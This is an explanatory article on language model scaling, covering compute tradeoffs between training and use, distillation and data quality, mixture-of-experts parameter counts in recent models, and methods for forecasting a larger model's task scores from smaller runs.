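The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter leaves out the compute needed to run the model after training. A developer who expects heavy use can save compute overall by training a smaller model on more text. Xiao, Cai and colleagues note in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) that running costs already exceed training costs.

The table below illustrates the tradeoff using Epoch's refit of the Chinchilla formula. Each model has the same estimated loss as PaLM 540B. The last two columns assume that users put 10 trillion tokens through each model.

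| Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Running compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Total (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 540 | 0.78 | 2.5 | 10.8 | 13.3 |
| 117 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 60 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 40 | 12 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| 30 | 33 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 6.5 |

The model with 117 billion parameters takes the least compute to train. The 60-billion-parameter model takes 23% more, but once trained it uses about half as much compute per token, so it makes up the difference after processing about 3 trillion tokens. Over 10 trillion tokens, it uses about a fifth less compute in total, including training. Shrinking the model further adds more training compute than it saves in use, because the amount of training text it needs grows very quickly.

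By this formula, no model with fewer than about 17 billion parameters could match PaLM's loss, however much text it was trained on. Its limited size alone would add more to the loss than PaLM's limited size and limited training text combined. Like the earlier estimates from this refit, this one extrapolates far beyond the fitted data and assumes an unlimited supply of fresh text.

Longer training doesn't fully explain the Qwen3 results. Alibaba trained Qwen3-4B on 9,000 tokens per parameter, but the formula still predicts a higher loss for it than for the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. Yet it scored higher on MMLU than the largest PaLM, so something else about its training must have helped.

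Google said that PaLM 2, the successor it released in 2023, was also smaller than PaLM, but it didn't publish a parameter count. Press reports have given figures, but Google hasn't confirmed them, so they can't show how many parameters the newer methods saved.

### Better text and larger teachers

Alibaba trained Qwen3 on twice as many tokens as its predecessor, Qwen2.5. The Qwen team found that each Qwen3 model performed about as well as a Qwen2.5 model roughly twice its size. For example, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 performed about as well as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and the 32-billion Qwen3 about as well as the 72-billion Qwen2.5. By the Chinchilla formula, doubling the number of training tokens lowers the loss of a 4-billion-parameter model by only about 0.007 nats, while enlarging the model to 7 billion parameters lowers it by 0.039, so most of the improvement probably came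 from the content of the text and other changes in training.

The team used Qwen2.5 models to clean up text from PDF documents and to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions with answers, and computer code. It labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by qualities such as subject and educational value, and tested different mixtures on small models. For about 5 trillion of the tokens, it gave extra weight to science, code and reasoning. Such text is more like exam questions than ordinary web pages are, so test scores may have risen more than the models' general ability.

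Another method is distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher", usually a larger model. The student can train on text that the teacher has written, or on the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. These probabilities provide more information per token than ordinary text, which shows only which token came next. For example, the student can learn that after "So long and thanks for", "all" is likely and "that" is less likely but plausible.

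Alibaba's Qwen team used distillation to post-train its smaller models. It reports that this gave better results than putting them through the four-stage process it used for the largest ones, and took a tenth of the GPU hours. The team still had to train the teacher models, and those GPU hours presumably aren't part of the comparison.

Xiao and colleagues compared several compressed models with the larger models they came from, and found that the compressed ones usually performed worse for their size. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a distilled model can be better than a model of the same size trained in the ordinary way and still use its parameters less efficiently than its teacher does.

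These methods make it hard to treat small models as proof that large ones were unnecessary. Qwen3's smaller models learned from text written by earlier models and from the answers of larger Qwen3 models, so their scores partly depend on those other models' parameters. But the teacher may not always need to be large. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that teachers weaker than the student could still help it when distillation took place during pre-training. In one comparison with 300 billion training tokens, a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters produced better downstream results than one with 8 billion. The experiments used fairly small models, and they don't show whether a small teacher could have written Qwen3's training text.

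### Longer answers in place of more parameters

A small model can also make up for its size by using more compute when it answers. A 4-billion-parameter model can write 135 tokens with the compute that PaLM needs to write one. It can use those tokens to work through a problem in smaller steps or check its result. The Qwen team found that letting Qwen3 reason longer before answering consistently improved its scores.

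A smaller model can lose much of its compute advantage by writing longer answers. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) reports how many tokens several models wrote while taking the Intelligence Index, the company's set of tests combined into one score. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 wrote about 260 million tokens, while the 397-billion-parameter model wrote 86 million. The larger model is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 17 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter per token, the smaller model's answers took 4.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the larger model's took 2.9 × 10¹⁸. The smaller model still needs far less memory and can run on a laptop.

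### How quickly is the necessary size falling?

Xiao and colleagues tried to measure the trend using capability density. They trained six small reference models and estimated how large a reference model trained on a trillion tokens would have to be to match another model's test scores. A model's density is this estimated size divided by its actual size. If a 4-billion-parameter model performs as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model would, its density is 3. Across 29 open models and five benchmarks, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, a trend they named the densing law.

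This measure counts longer training as an increase in density. By the Chinchilla formula, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens has about the same loss as a 29-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion. The smaller model's density would therefore be 3.6 without any improvement in text or methods. The largest reference model had only 0.8 billion parameters, so the estimated sizes of strong models are extrapolated far beyond the reference data.

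A doubling time of 3.3 months fits Stanford HAI's comparison, in which the model size needed halved about every 3.4 months. The halving time is nearly six months if the comparison starts with Chinchilla. The fast trend also didn't continue on MMLU. If the size needed had kept halving every 3.3 months after Phi-3-mini, a model with about 30 million parameters would have passed 60% by March 2026. The smallest Qwen3.5 model has more than 25 times as many parameters and scored 48.5% on the corrected version of the test.

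Ho and colleagues estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. That is an eightfold reduction over two years, compared with more than 150-fold under the densing law. The two estimates measure different things, because Ho and colleagues studied training compute and the prediction of ordinary text instead of parameters and test scores. Their estimate is also very uncertain. When they combined ten versions of their formula, the 95% interval for the halving time ran from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

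Ho and colleagues also found little sign that models up to 2021 made better use of each parameter. They attribute 56% of the improvement between a 2018 transformer and Gopher to more parameters, 31% to more text, 11% to more efficient use of text, and only 1.5% to more efficient use of parameters. They can't separate the effects of better text from those of better methods of learning from it. They caution that their results aren't compelling evidence that extremely small models can match much larger ones.

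The price of using a model that scores just over 60% on MMLU has also fallen, from about $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents, according to Scientific American. Better hardware contributed, but its energy efficiency improved by only about 40% a year, so it can't account for most of the nearly 300-fold drop.

### Rare facts still take up parameters

A model can learn one general method for solving many problems, but it has to store each isolated fact separately. If a university could have been founded in any of about 500 years, recording the right one takes about 9 bits, and better training can't reduce that by much. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li tested whether newer models fit more such facts into the same number of parameters than older ones. He wrote or collected 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, including some about the founding years of institutions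 and the work of little-known researchers.

Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of parameter count across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Among models of the same size, newer ones gained only 0.13 percentage points of accuracy a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas the densing law would predict 1.29 points. Li's selection of questions may exaggerate the link with size, because he dropped any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right.

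Artificial Analysis' tests, which don't apply that filter, suggest the same thing. Between two generations of 4-billion-parameter Qwen models, the Intelligence Index score rose from 18 to 27, but accuracy on a test of factual knowledge only rose from 12.7% to 12.8%. The newer 9-billion-parameter model reached 14.7%. When these small models didn't answer correctly, they gave a wrong answer about four times in five instead of declining to answer.

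Size matters less for facts that appear often in the training text. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) combines model size and topic frequency in one formula for factual recall. It cites earlier work by Kandpal and colleagues in which accuracy rose with the number of training documents that mentioned the subject. A small model may therefore answer questions about famous people and events well but fail on obscure ones. Access to a search engine or database can help, because the model can then look up facts instead of storing them.

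## How large are the leading models now, and what do their parameter counts mean?

While small models were catching up with PaLM, developers also built models several times its size. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about five times as many as PaLM. But Kimi K3 does about a fifth as much computation per token as PaLM, because it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token. Most very large models now have this design, so their total parameter counts, unlike PaLM's, don't measure how much computation they do per token.

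### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

In a dense transformer, the feed-forward part of each layer is a single network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces it with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026), a theoretical paper on these models, describes the usual method, in which the router picks a fixed number K of experts. For each token, the layer goes through four steps:

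1. The router computes a score for every expert from the token's list of numbers.
2. It keeps the K experts with the highest scores and skips the rest.
3. Each chosen expert processes the token's list.
4. The layer rescales the chosen experts' scores so that they add up to 1, multiplies each expert's output by its score, and adds the results.

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and K is 2. The first two experts run, and their scores become 0.625 and 0.375. The other two don't run for this token, though the router may choose them for the next one. Each mixture-of-experts layer has its own experts, which are selected separately from those in other layers.

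Many models also have shared experts, which process every token. According to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on merging versions of DeepSeek's models, DeepSeek-V3 uses shared experts to capture general patterns, and its router selects 8 of 256 other experts for each token.

A router can also send most tokens to a few experts, so the others learn little and the chips holding them sit idle. Developers therefore adjust the routing during training to spread the tokens out. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its latest model family, describes a small penalty for extreme imbalance within a single text. In the first few layers, DeepSeek replaced learned routing with a fixed rule that assigns experts based on which token it is.

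Training rewards only the experts' combined output, so an "expert" need not specialise in a subject such as law or chemistry. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* points out that if two experts make similar predictions, changes in one can partly cancel changes in the other. A model can therefore predict well even if its experts have no clear division of labour.

### Memory depends on the total, computation on the active part

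Each token uses only a few experts, but different tokens use different ones. If Kimi K3's routers picked 16 of the 896 experts in each layer at random for each token, 100 tokens would together use about 84% of them. The chips therefore normally have to hold all the experts, and the total parameter count determines how much memory that takes.

The computation per token depends mostly on the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, three times as many as PaLM, of which 49 billion are active for each token. At two operations per active parameter, it needs about 9.8 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, an eleventh of PaLM's 1.1 × 10¹². But training it took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule, nearly four times PaLM's total, because DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens, 42 times as many as Google used for PaLM.

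According to the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, 92 of the model's 93 layers have experts, each of which takes in a list of 3,584 numbers and has an internal width of 3,072. If each expert contains three matrices of that size, as is common in recent designs, it holds 33 million parameters, and all the experts together hold 2.72 trillion, or 97% of the model. The 16 experts chosen in each layer would then account for only 49 billion of the 104 billion active parameters. Most of the rest belong to attention and other parts that run for every token, so Kimi K3 uses 3.7% of its parameters but only 1.8% of its experts.

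Memory also depends on how many bytes each parameter takes. DeepSeek stores V4's routed experts at half a byte per parameter. If all of V4-Pro's parameters were stored that way, it would need 0.8 terabytes, less than the 1.08 terabytes PaLM needs at two bytes per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li found that reducing parameters to half a byte after training made a model lose much of its stored knowledge. DeepSeek and Moonshot instead introduce the lower precision during post-training, which lets the model adapt to it. Even so, a trillion half-byte parameters may still hold less knowledge than a trillion two-byte ones.

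For very long inputs, the active count is also a poor guide to computation, because attention to earlier tokens accounts for most of it. DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs only 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor V3.2, even though it has more active parameters. DeepSeek achieved this by compressing the stored information about earlier tokens that attention uses.

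### Do extra experts lower the loss?

It isn't obvious whether a scaling law should use active or total parameters. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 673 tokens per active parameter, far above the Chinchilla ratio, but on 21 per total parameter, almost exactly that ratio. Experiments on dense models can't show which ratio matters, because the two counts are the same in those models.

Clark and colleagues studied this in 2022 by modelling the loss as a function of model size and the number of experts. They found that adding experts helped less as models grew, which would make the design least useful for the largest models. Hoffmann and colleagues objected that Clark's team might have underestimated the benefit because they trained every model on the same number of tokens. When the amount of text is fixed, larger models are increasingly limited by a lack of it, and extra parameters of any kind do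 little to help. Each expert also sees fewer tokens as the number of experts rises.

*DeepSeekMoE* (2024), which introduced DeepSeek's version of the design, includes a small comparison that shows what inactive parameters can contribute. The table gives scores on ARC-easy, a set of easier school science questions. Its parameter counts include only the experts or, for dense models, the equivalent feed-forward networks.

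| Model | Total expert parameters (billions) | Active expert parameters (billions) | ARC-easy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller dense model | 0.47 | 0.47 | 43.9 |
| Mixture of experts | 1.9 | 0.24 | 49.4 |
| Larger dense model | 1.89 | 1.89 | 51.9 |

The mixture-of-experts model clearly beat a dense model with twice as many active expert parameters. It came within 2.5 points of a dense model with the same total, while using an eighth as many expert parameters per token. On this test, inactive parameters helped, but less than parameters that run for every token. The result comes from a single benchmark and from models that are tiny by current standards.

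Developers have since built much larger models. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32.6 billion of them active. Moonshot reported that results kept improving as it raised the total number of parameters while holding the active number fixed.

The review also explains why developers can't add experts without limit. With more experts, the router computes more scores, the chips exchange more data, and the work splits into many small matrix multiplications, which chips handle inefficiently. In a batch of 1,000 tokens, each DeepSeek-V3 expert receives about 31 tokens on average and each Kimi K3 expert about 18. Fetching an expert's parameters from memory takes the same time however few tokens the expert processes, so at some point a design that needs fewer operations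 no longer runs faster.

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) tries to include these hardware costs in a single scaling law, fitted to 150 models. The law has separate terms for total parameters, active parameters, the share of experts left idle, the size of the experts and the amount of text. Unlike Clark and colleagues' experiments, these runs varied the amount of text, from 2.9 to 56 billion tokens. The largest model had 79 billion total parameters, and the run with the most compute used 8.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. V4-Pro has 20 times as many parameters and used about 12,000 times as much compute, so applying such a law to current models means extrapolating much further than Hoffmann and colleagues did from their experiments to Chinchilla.

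Extra experts may also worsen the effects of a shortage of text. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit more than dense ones when developers repeat the training text. Its largest comparison is between a dense model with 1 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 1 billion active parameters and 8.5 billion in total. If inactive parameters count too, the result fits Lovelace and colleagues' finding that the penalty for repetition grows with the number of parameters per unique token. Developers with limited text therefore need to consider the risk of overfitting when they add experts, even though extra experts add little computation.

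### From 47 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion

For about two years after PaLM, most models with published sizes were smaller than it. Mixtral-8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in late 2023, had 46.7 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. Even the largest Llama 3.1, a dense model that Meta released in 2024, had only 405 billion.

DeepSeek-V3 passed PaLM's total at the end of 2024. In September 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3-Max, with more than a trillion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, as reported in The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date*. The totals then rose quickly in 2026:

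| Model | Released | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 | 41 | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2,800 | 104 | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 2,400 | 95 | 4.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1,050 | 52 | 5.0% |
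| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | 2,400 | 71 | 3.0% |
| MiniMax M4 | December 2026 | 2,740 | 66 | 2.4% |

All of these figures come from the developers. Mistral AI published its own in *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) and *Mistral Large 4* (2026). The figures for Alibaba and MiniMax, another Chinese company, come from press reports of company statements: Dunya News' *Alibaba unveils its most capable AI model to date* (a Reuters story), Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model* and Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips*.

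From DeepSeek-V3 to MiniMax M4, total parameters quadrupled while active parameters rose by less than 80%. None of the eight models uses as many parameters per token as GPT-3 did in 2020, when it used all 175 billion. The models of 2026 therefore have the most total parameters of any with published sizes, but they use less computation per token than the leading models of 2020 to 2022.

A larger total also doesn't guarantee a better model. Infobae's *La china MiniMax lanza su nueva IA* (2026) reports that Vals AI, an independent testing company, ranked M4 15th of 45 models on its general index. Mistral Large 4 uses slightly more parameters per token than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although it has a third fewer in total. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model's router picks 4 of 128 experts, a much smaller pool than Kimi K3's, and adds one shared expert.

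### Why developers are adding parameters again

Moonshot gives efficiency as its main reason. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) claims that the model converts compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2. The company credits a combination of running a smaller share of the experts for each token, two changes to the network's design, and better text and training methods, so the claim doesn't show how much the additional parameters contributed. Alibaba likewise said that running only 95 billion of Qwen3.8-Max's parameters at a time reduced costs and delays. This explains how a company can afford a large total parameter count, but not what it gains from one.

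DeepSeek's results suggest what the gain might be. The company trained V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and 13 billion active, on 32 trillion tokens, almost as many as it used for V4-Pro. With both models set to reason for as long as possible, V4-Flash scored lower on tests of knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to its smaller size. Given more tokens to think with, it did about as well as V4-Pro on reasoning. It also matched V4-Pro on several agent tests, which involve long tasks that require tools, but fell behind on the hardest ones. This agrees with the evidence that rare facts take up parameters, while longer answers can make up for a smaller model on some reasoning tasks.

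Huxiu's *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大”* (2026), a commentary on the renewed growth, makes a similar argument about agents. A long task may involve searching, reading images, writing code and recovering from errors, and a weakness in any of these can ruin the attempt. If a task has 50 steps, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes without an error about 61% of the time, and one that gets each right 99.5% of the time does so about 78% of the time. The commentary suggests that a larger total parameter count provides room for those skills, but it offers no experiment that separates this from the effect of training models on long tasks.

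Funding is another likely reason. DeepSeek long relied on its founder's investment firm for money and became known for training V3 cheaply, at a stated cost of $5.6 million for rented chips. By September 2026 it had raised about $7 billion from outside investors and was close to raising as much again. Huxiu cites reports that DeepSeek was then training a model with about 2 trillion parameters and planned a later one with 8 trillion.

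Such plans can change or take longer than expected. Huxiu also reports that in September Alibaba's chief executive announced a next generation with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba released two months later, had 2.4 trillion, the same as its predecessor.

### Estimates for models with unpublished sizes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish parameter counts for their closed models. According to the Reuters story in Dunya News, Chinese companies publish theirs partly to attract developers, who can usually download their models. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, so a company that releases a model for download has little reason to keep its size secret.

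There are only estimates for the closed models. The Standard (2026) carried a Reuters summary of an August *Financial Times* report, which quoted industry estimates of about 8 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and about 5 trillion for its Fable 5. The same report said that ByteDance was pre-training a model with up to 10 trillion, which Reuters couldn't verify. The summary doesn't give a method for the Anthropic estimates, so they don't belong in a table with the published figures.

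Prices don't help much in checking these estimates. Kimi K3 and MiniMax M4 have nearly the same total number of parameters, but Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens and MiniMax charges $3.10. Kimi K3 has only 1.6 times as many active parameters as MiniMax M4, so differences in computation can't account for most of the gap. The price a company charges also depends on its chips, its software and the profit it wants.

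Tests of obscure facts are more promising, because scores on Li's questions rose steadily with the logarithm of size in open models. But because the relationship is logarithmic, a small error in the score produces a large error in the estimated size. Anthropic may also train on different text from the open models, which would shift the score without any change in size.

Even an exact total parameter count would leave the computation per token uncertain, because the share of parameters active for each token varies between models. It ranges from 2.4% to 6.1% in the eight models with published sizes. If Mythos 5 had exactly 8 trillion parameters, that range would imply about 190 to 490 billion active parameters.

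### Can outsiders credit the recent gains to size?

To attribute an improvement to parameter count, a researcher needs to compare models that differ in little besides size. The three PaLM models came close to this. Outsiders don't know how large closed models are, how much text they were trained on, or how much post-training they received. If Mythos 5 outperforms a smaller model, any of these differences could be the reason.

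DeepSeek's V4-Flash, which has published details, shows how much factors other than parameter count and pre-training compute can matter. It has about half as many parameters as PaLM and, by the 6ND rule, used almost exactly as much compute in pre-training, 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek nevertheless reports reasoning scores comparable to those of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model released more than three years after PaLM. Since V4-Flash is smaller than PaLM and used about the same pre-training compute, its advantage probably comes from better text, a better design, more post-training and long written reasoning.

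Alibaba's two 2026 flagships show the same thing over a shorter period. Qwen4-Max has the same total parameter count as Qwen3.8-Max and a quarter fewer active parameters, yet Alibaba says it completes the tasks in one of its own tests for an average of $1.67, down from $4.43. Nobody outside Alibaba has verified those figures. If Alibaba had kept both sizes secret, an observer could easily have assumed the newer model was better because it was larger.

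Even when developers publish model sizes, the effects of total and active parameters are hard to separate. V4-Pro and V4-Flash are the closest recent equivalent to the PaLM family, but V4-Pro has 5.6 times the total parameters and 3.8 times the active ones, so its higher knowledge scores could come from extra storage, extra computation per token, or both. Separating these would take models with the same active count and different totals, trained on the same text with the same post-training. *DeepSeekMoE* and the 2026 scaling studies make such comparisons with small models, but no developer has published one at the size of the leading models.

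## Can a larger model's abilities be forecast from smaller ones?

Developers want to know what a large model will be able to do before they pay to train it. Scaling laws predict loss, but users care about performance on tasks, so the usual forecast has two steps. Researchers first train a series of small models and fit a law that predicts loss from compute. They then fit a second curve that converts loss into a score on a particular task. To forecast a larger model's score, they predict its loss with the law and convert that loss with the curve.

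The second curve is often a logistic function:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k × (L − L₀)))

L is the loss, b is the score from guessing, and a is how far the score can rise above b. L₀ is the loss at which the score has risen halfway, and k sets how steeply it rises. On a test with four options per question, b would be 25% and a would be 75%. If L₀ were 2.0 nats and k were 10, the model would score 34% at a loss of 2.2 nats, 62.5% at 2.0 and 91% at 1.8.

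Meta used a version of this method for Llama 3, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). Meta first predicted the loss on a test's correct answers, then converted that loss into accuracy.

Small errors in the first step can become large ones in the second. In the example above, a loss 0.045 nats lower than predicted would raise the score from 62.5% to about 71%. Epoch's refit of the Chinchilla formula gives 0.045 nats as the entire difference in loss between PaLM 62B and PaLM 540B.

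### Different laws that fit the same runs

The first step can fail because several laws may fit the small models equally well but disagree about large ones. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) tested this on four published sets of training runs, including the Chinchilla data that Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed. They fitted the usual five-constant formula with the standard procedure, which adjusts the constants from many starting points and keeps the best fit. They then searched for other constants that fitted the runs at least as well, and compared the forecasts at 300 times the compute of the largest run. The most optimistic and most pessimistic laws differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

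Better fitting would remove some of this disagreement. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that the standard procedure's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. To find the lowest possible error, they divided the range of possible constants into boxes, calculated the smallest error that any constants in each box could give, and discarded every box that couldn't contain the best fit. But even with errors within 1% of the minimum, two laws fitted to an artificial data set differed 75-fold in the compute they predicted.

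These factors look smaller when converted into loss. By Epoch's refit, using 14 times PaLM's compute would lower the best achievable loss by about 0.045 nats, and using 146 times as much would lower it by about 0.071. In the logistic example, those differences would change the forecast score by 8 to 13 points. An error of that size is too large for choosing between two similar designs, but it may be acceptable for estimating roughly what a run will produce.

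Researchers can also miss a scaling law if they tune the small models poorly. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. At each size, it tried different combinations of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate). No law was visible with four combinations. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated badly, and it became accurate only with 256.

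Larger models were less sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few combinations will therefore tend to leave the smallest models furthest from their best loss, and so overestimate the benefit of adding parameters. The researchers warn that even with thorough tuning, small errors compound when a scaling law is extended to larger models.

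### Scores that don't follow the loss

The second step assumes that a lower loss reliably brings a higher score. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) tested this on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough to follow a simple formula. As the loss improved, scores on the other 28 fell, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend.

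Part of the problem is that the loss depends on the text used to measure it. Gadre and colleagues trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a more varied collection. They tested both on CoQA, which involves answering questions in a conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when the loss was averaged over web text, but the C4 models seemed to do better when it was averaged over computer code. RedPajama contains more code, so its models probably had a lower loss on code without being better at conversation.

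Comparing only models trained on the same text avoids this problem. Du and colleagues found that such models get similar scores when their loss is equal, whatever their size, and *Small-Scale Experiments* cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that found the same across different designs. A curve fitted to one developer's models may therefore work for that developer's next model but not another company's.

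The trend found for a task can also depend on how the experiment is set up. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that appeared in both Gadre's study and a later one, and three of them showed different trends in the two studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second, where each question had more answer options. BoolQ showed no trend in the second study because the models in that study covered too narrow a range of losses.

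The BoolQ result suggests that some irregular tasks would look regular in a better experiment, so 39% isn't a fixed limit on what researchers can predict. Averages over many tasks are also easier to predict than results on single tasks. Gadre and colleagues found that average error followed the loss closely, and PaLM's BIG-bench average rose smoothly while individual scores jumped.

### Going straight from compute to score

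Krajewski and colleagues, who worked at Apple, removed the intermediate step. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to each of 12 tests:

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

Q is the score, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 1. C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each test. Under this formula, scores can rise slowly at first and then rapidly. If α is 0.3, each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln(Q). A model that starts at 2% would then score 14%, 37%, 61%, 78% and 88% after successive tenfold increases.

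The researchers fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across the 12 tests, the predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points. The error was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of school science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct formula's average error was 2.0% of the true score, compared with 6.4% for the two-step method with a logistic curve and 6.7% with a straight line.

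They also fitted a version with separate terms for parameters and text, like the Chinchilla formula without its floor:

−ln(Q) = A / N^α + B / D^β

This version's average error was 6.4% of the true score on held-out runs, which included models trained on unusually large amounts of text for their size. A forecaster could use it to compare a larger model with one trained for longer, which the compute-only formula doesn't allow.

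These results are compatible with the finding that most tasks are irregular, because Krajewski and colleagues studied an easier problem. They chose popular tests, used the same training method throughout, and left out scores less than five points above chance when fitting the compute formula. The formula can therefore predict further improvement in an ability that small models already have, but not when an ability they lack will appear. It also depends on the mixture of training text. When the researchers trained models on C4 alone, scores on general questions still followed the formula, but scores on code and mathematics were no better than chance.

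OpenAI attempted a longer extrapolation for GPT-4. According to Krajewski and colleagues, it fitted a power law to smaller models, some trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's result on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. It predicted the mean log pass rate, which is the logarithm of the share of attempts that succeed on each problem, averaged over all problems. A rise from 0.1% to 1% on a problem counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, so this measure shows progress that would barely change ordinary accuracy.

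The extrapolation succeeded, but the mean log pass rate doesn't determine how many problems a model will solve. A model that solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts has the same mean log pass rate as one that solves one problem every time and the other in 1% of attempts. The first model's average pass rate is 10%, while the second's is 50.5%. OpenAI also noted that performance on individual problems could get worse with scale while the overall trend stayed smooth.

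### Forecasting the best that a budget can buy

Most developers don't have a family of models that differ only in size. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead used scores from about 7,000 models that many developers released between 2022 and 2026. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the 98th percentile of scores as a practical limit on what models could achieve after post-training. At 10²⁴ FLOP, this limit was 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics test.

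They then checked whether a limit estimated from earlier models held for later ones, which would mean that about 98% of the later models scored at or below it. On four of six tests, the share was within two percentage points of that. On the mathematics test, newer models kept exceeding the old limit, which suggests that post-training was still raising the scores models could reach with a given amount of compute.

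An error below two points does not by itself show that a limit is accurate, because a limit set far too high would cover 100% of later models and still be only two points off. Zhang, Jin and colleagues also used a measure that penalises such limits, and compute improved the forecasts on that measure too. The average coverage error was 2.2 points for their curve and 3.6 points for a limit that ignored compute. The check used later models, but only at amounts of compute that earlier models had already used, so it did not test forecasts for larger models.

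### Predicting the rest of a training run

Another approach is to start the large run and forecast how it will end. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Hu and colleagues trained a small network to do this. It predicts a model's test scores for the last 80% of training from the scores in the first 20% and the probabilities the model gives to each token of a sample text. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were wrong by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. It picked the better of two training runs 76.6% of the time.

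Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curves an advantage by supplying the true later loss rather than a predicted one. But the curves didn't use the early scores of the run being forecast, and those scores account for most of the network's lead. On MMLU, the average error was 3.57 points for the logistic curves, 2.11 for a version of the network that used only the early scores, and 2.02 for the full network.

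The network also did better than the logistic curves on unfamiliar models. Hu and colleagues trained it on runs of models with up to 1 billion parameters, then tested it on Pythia models with up to 12 billion and on a 7-billion-parameter model of a different design. The logistic curves' error was about four times as high on these models as on new runs of familiar ones. This kind of forecast could save a developer most of the cost of a disappointing run, but it can't help the developer decide whether to start one.

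### Scoring models on expert solutions

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of ability in models that can't yet solve a task. They gave each model a complete solution written by an expert and recorded how well the model predicted each token, for example whether the right token was among its five most likely. A model may give a key step high probability when it comes up in the solution, even if the model couldn't find that step by itself.

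One study tested 18 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six hard tests of mathematics, science and programming. It used scores on four of the tests to learn how to weight 80 measurements of each model, then used the weighted measurements to predict how the models would rank on the other two. The rank correlation with the models' actual scores averaged 0.81, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Ranking the models by their loss on ordinary web text gave 0.36. The measurements also roughly halved the error in forecasts of accuracy over an 18-fold range of training compute.

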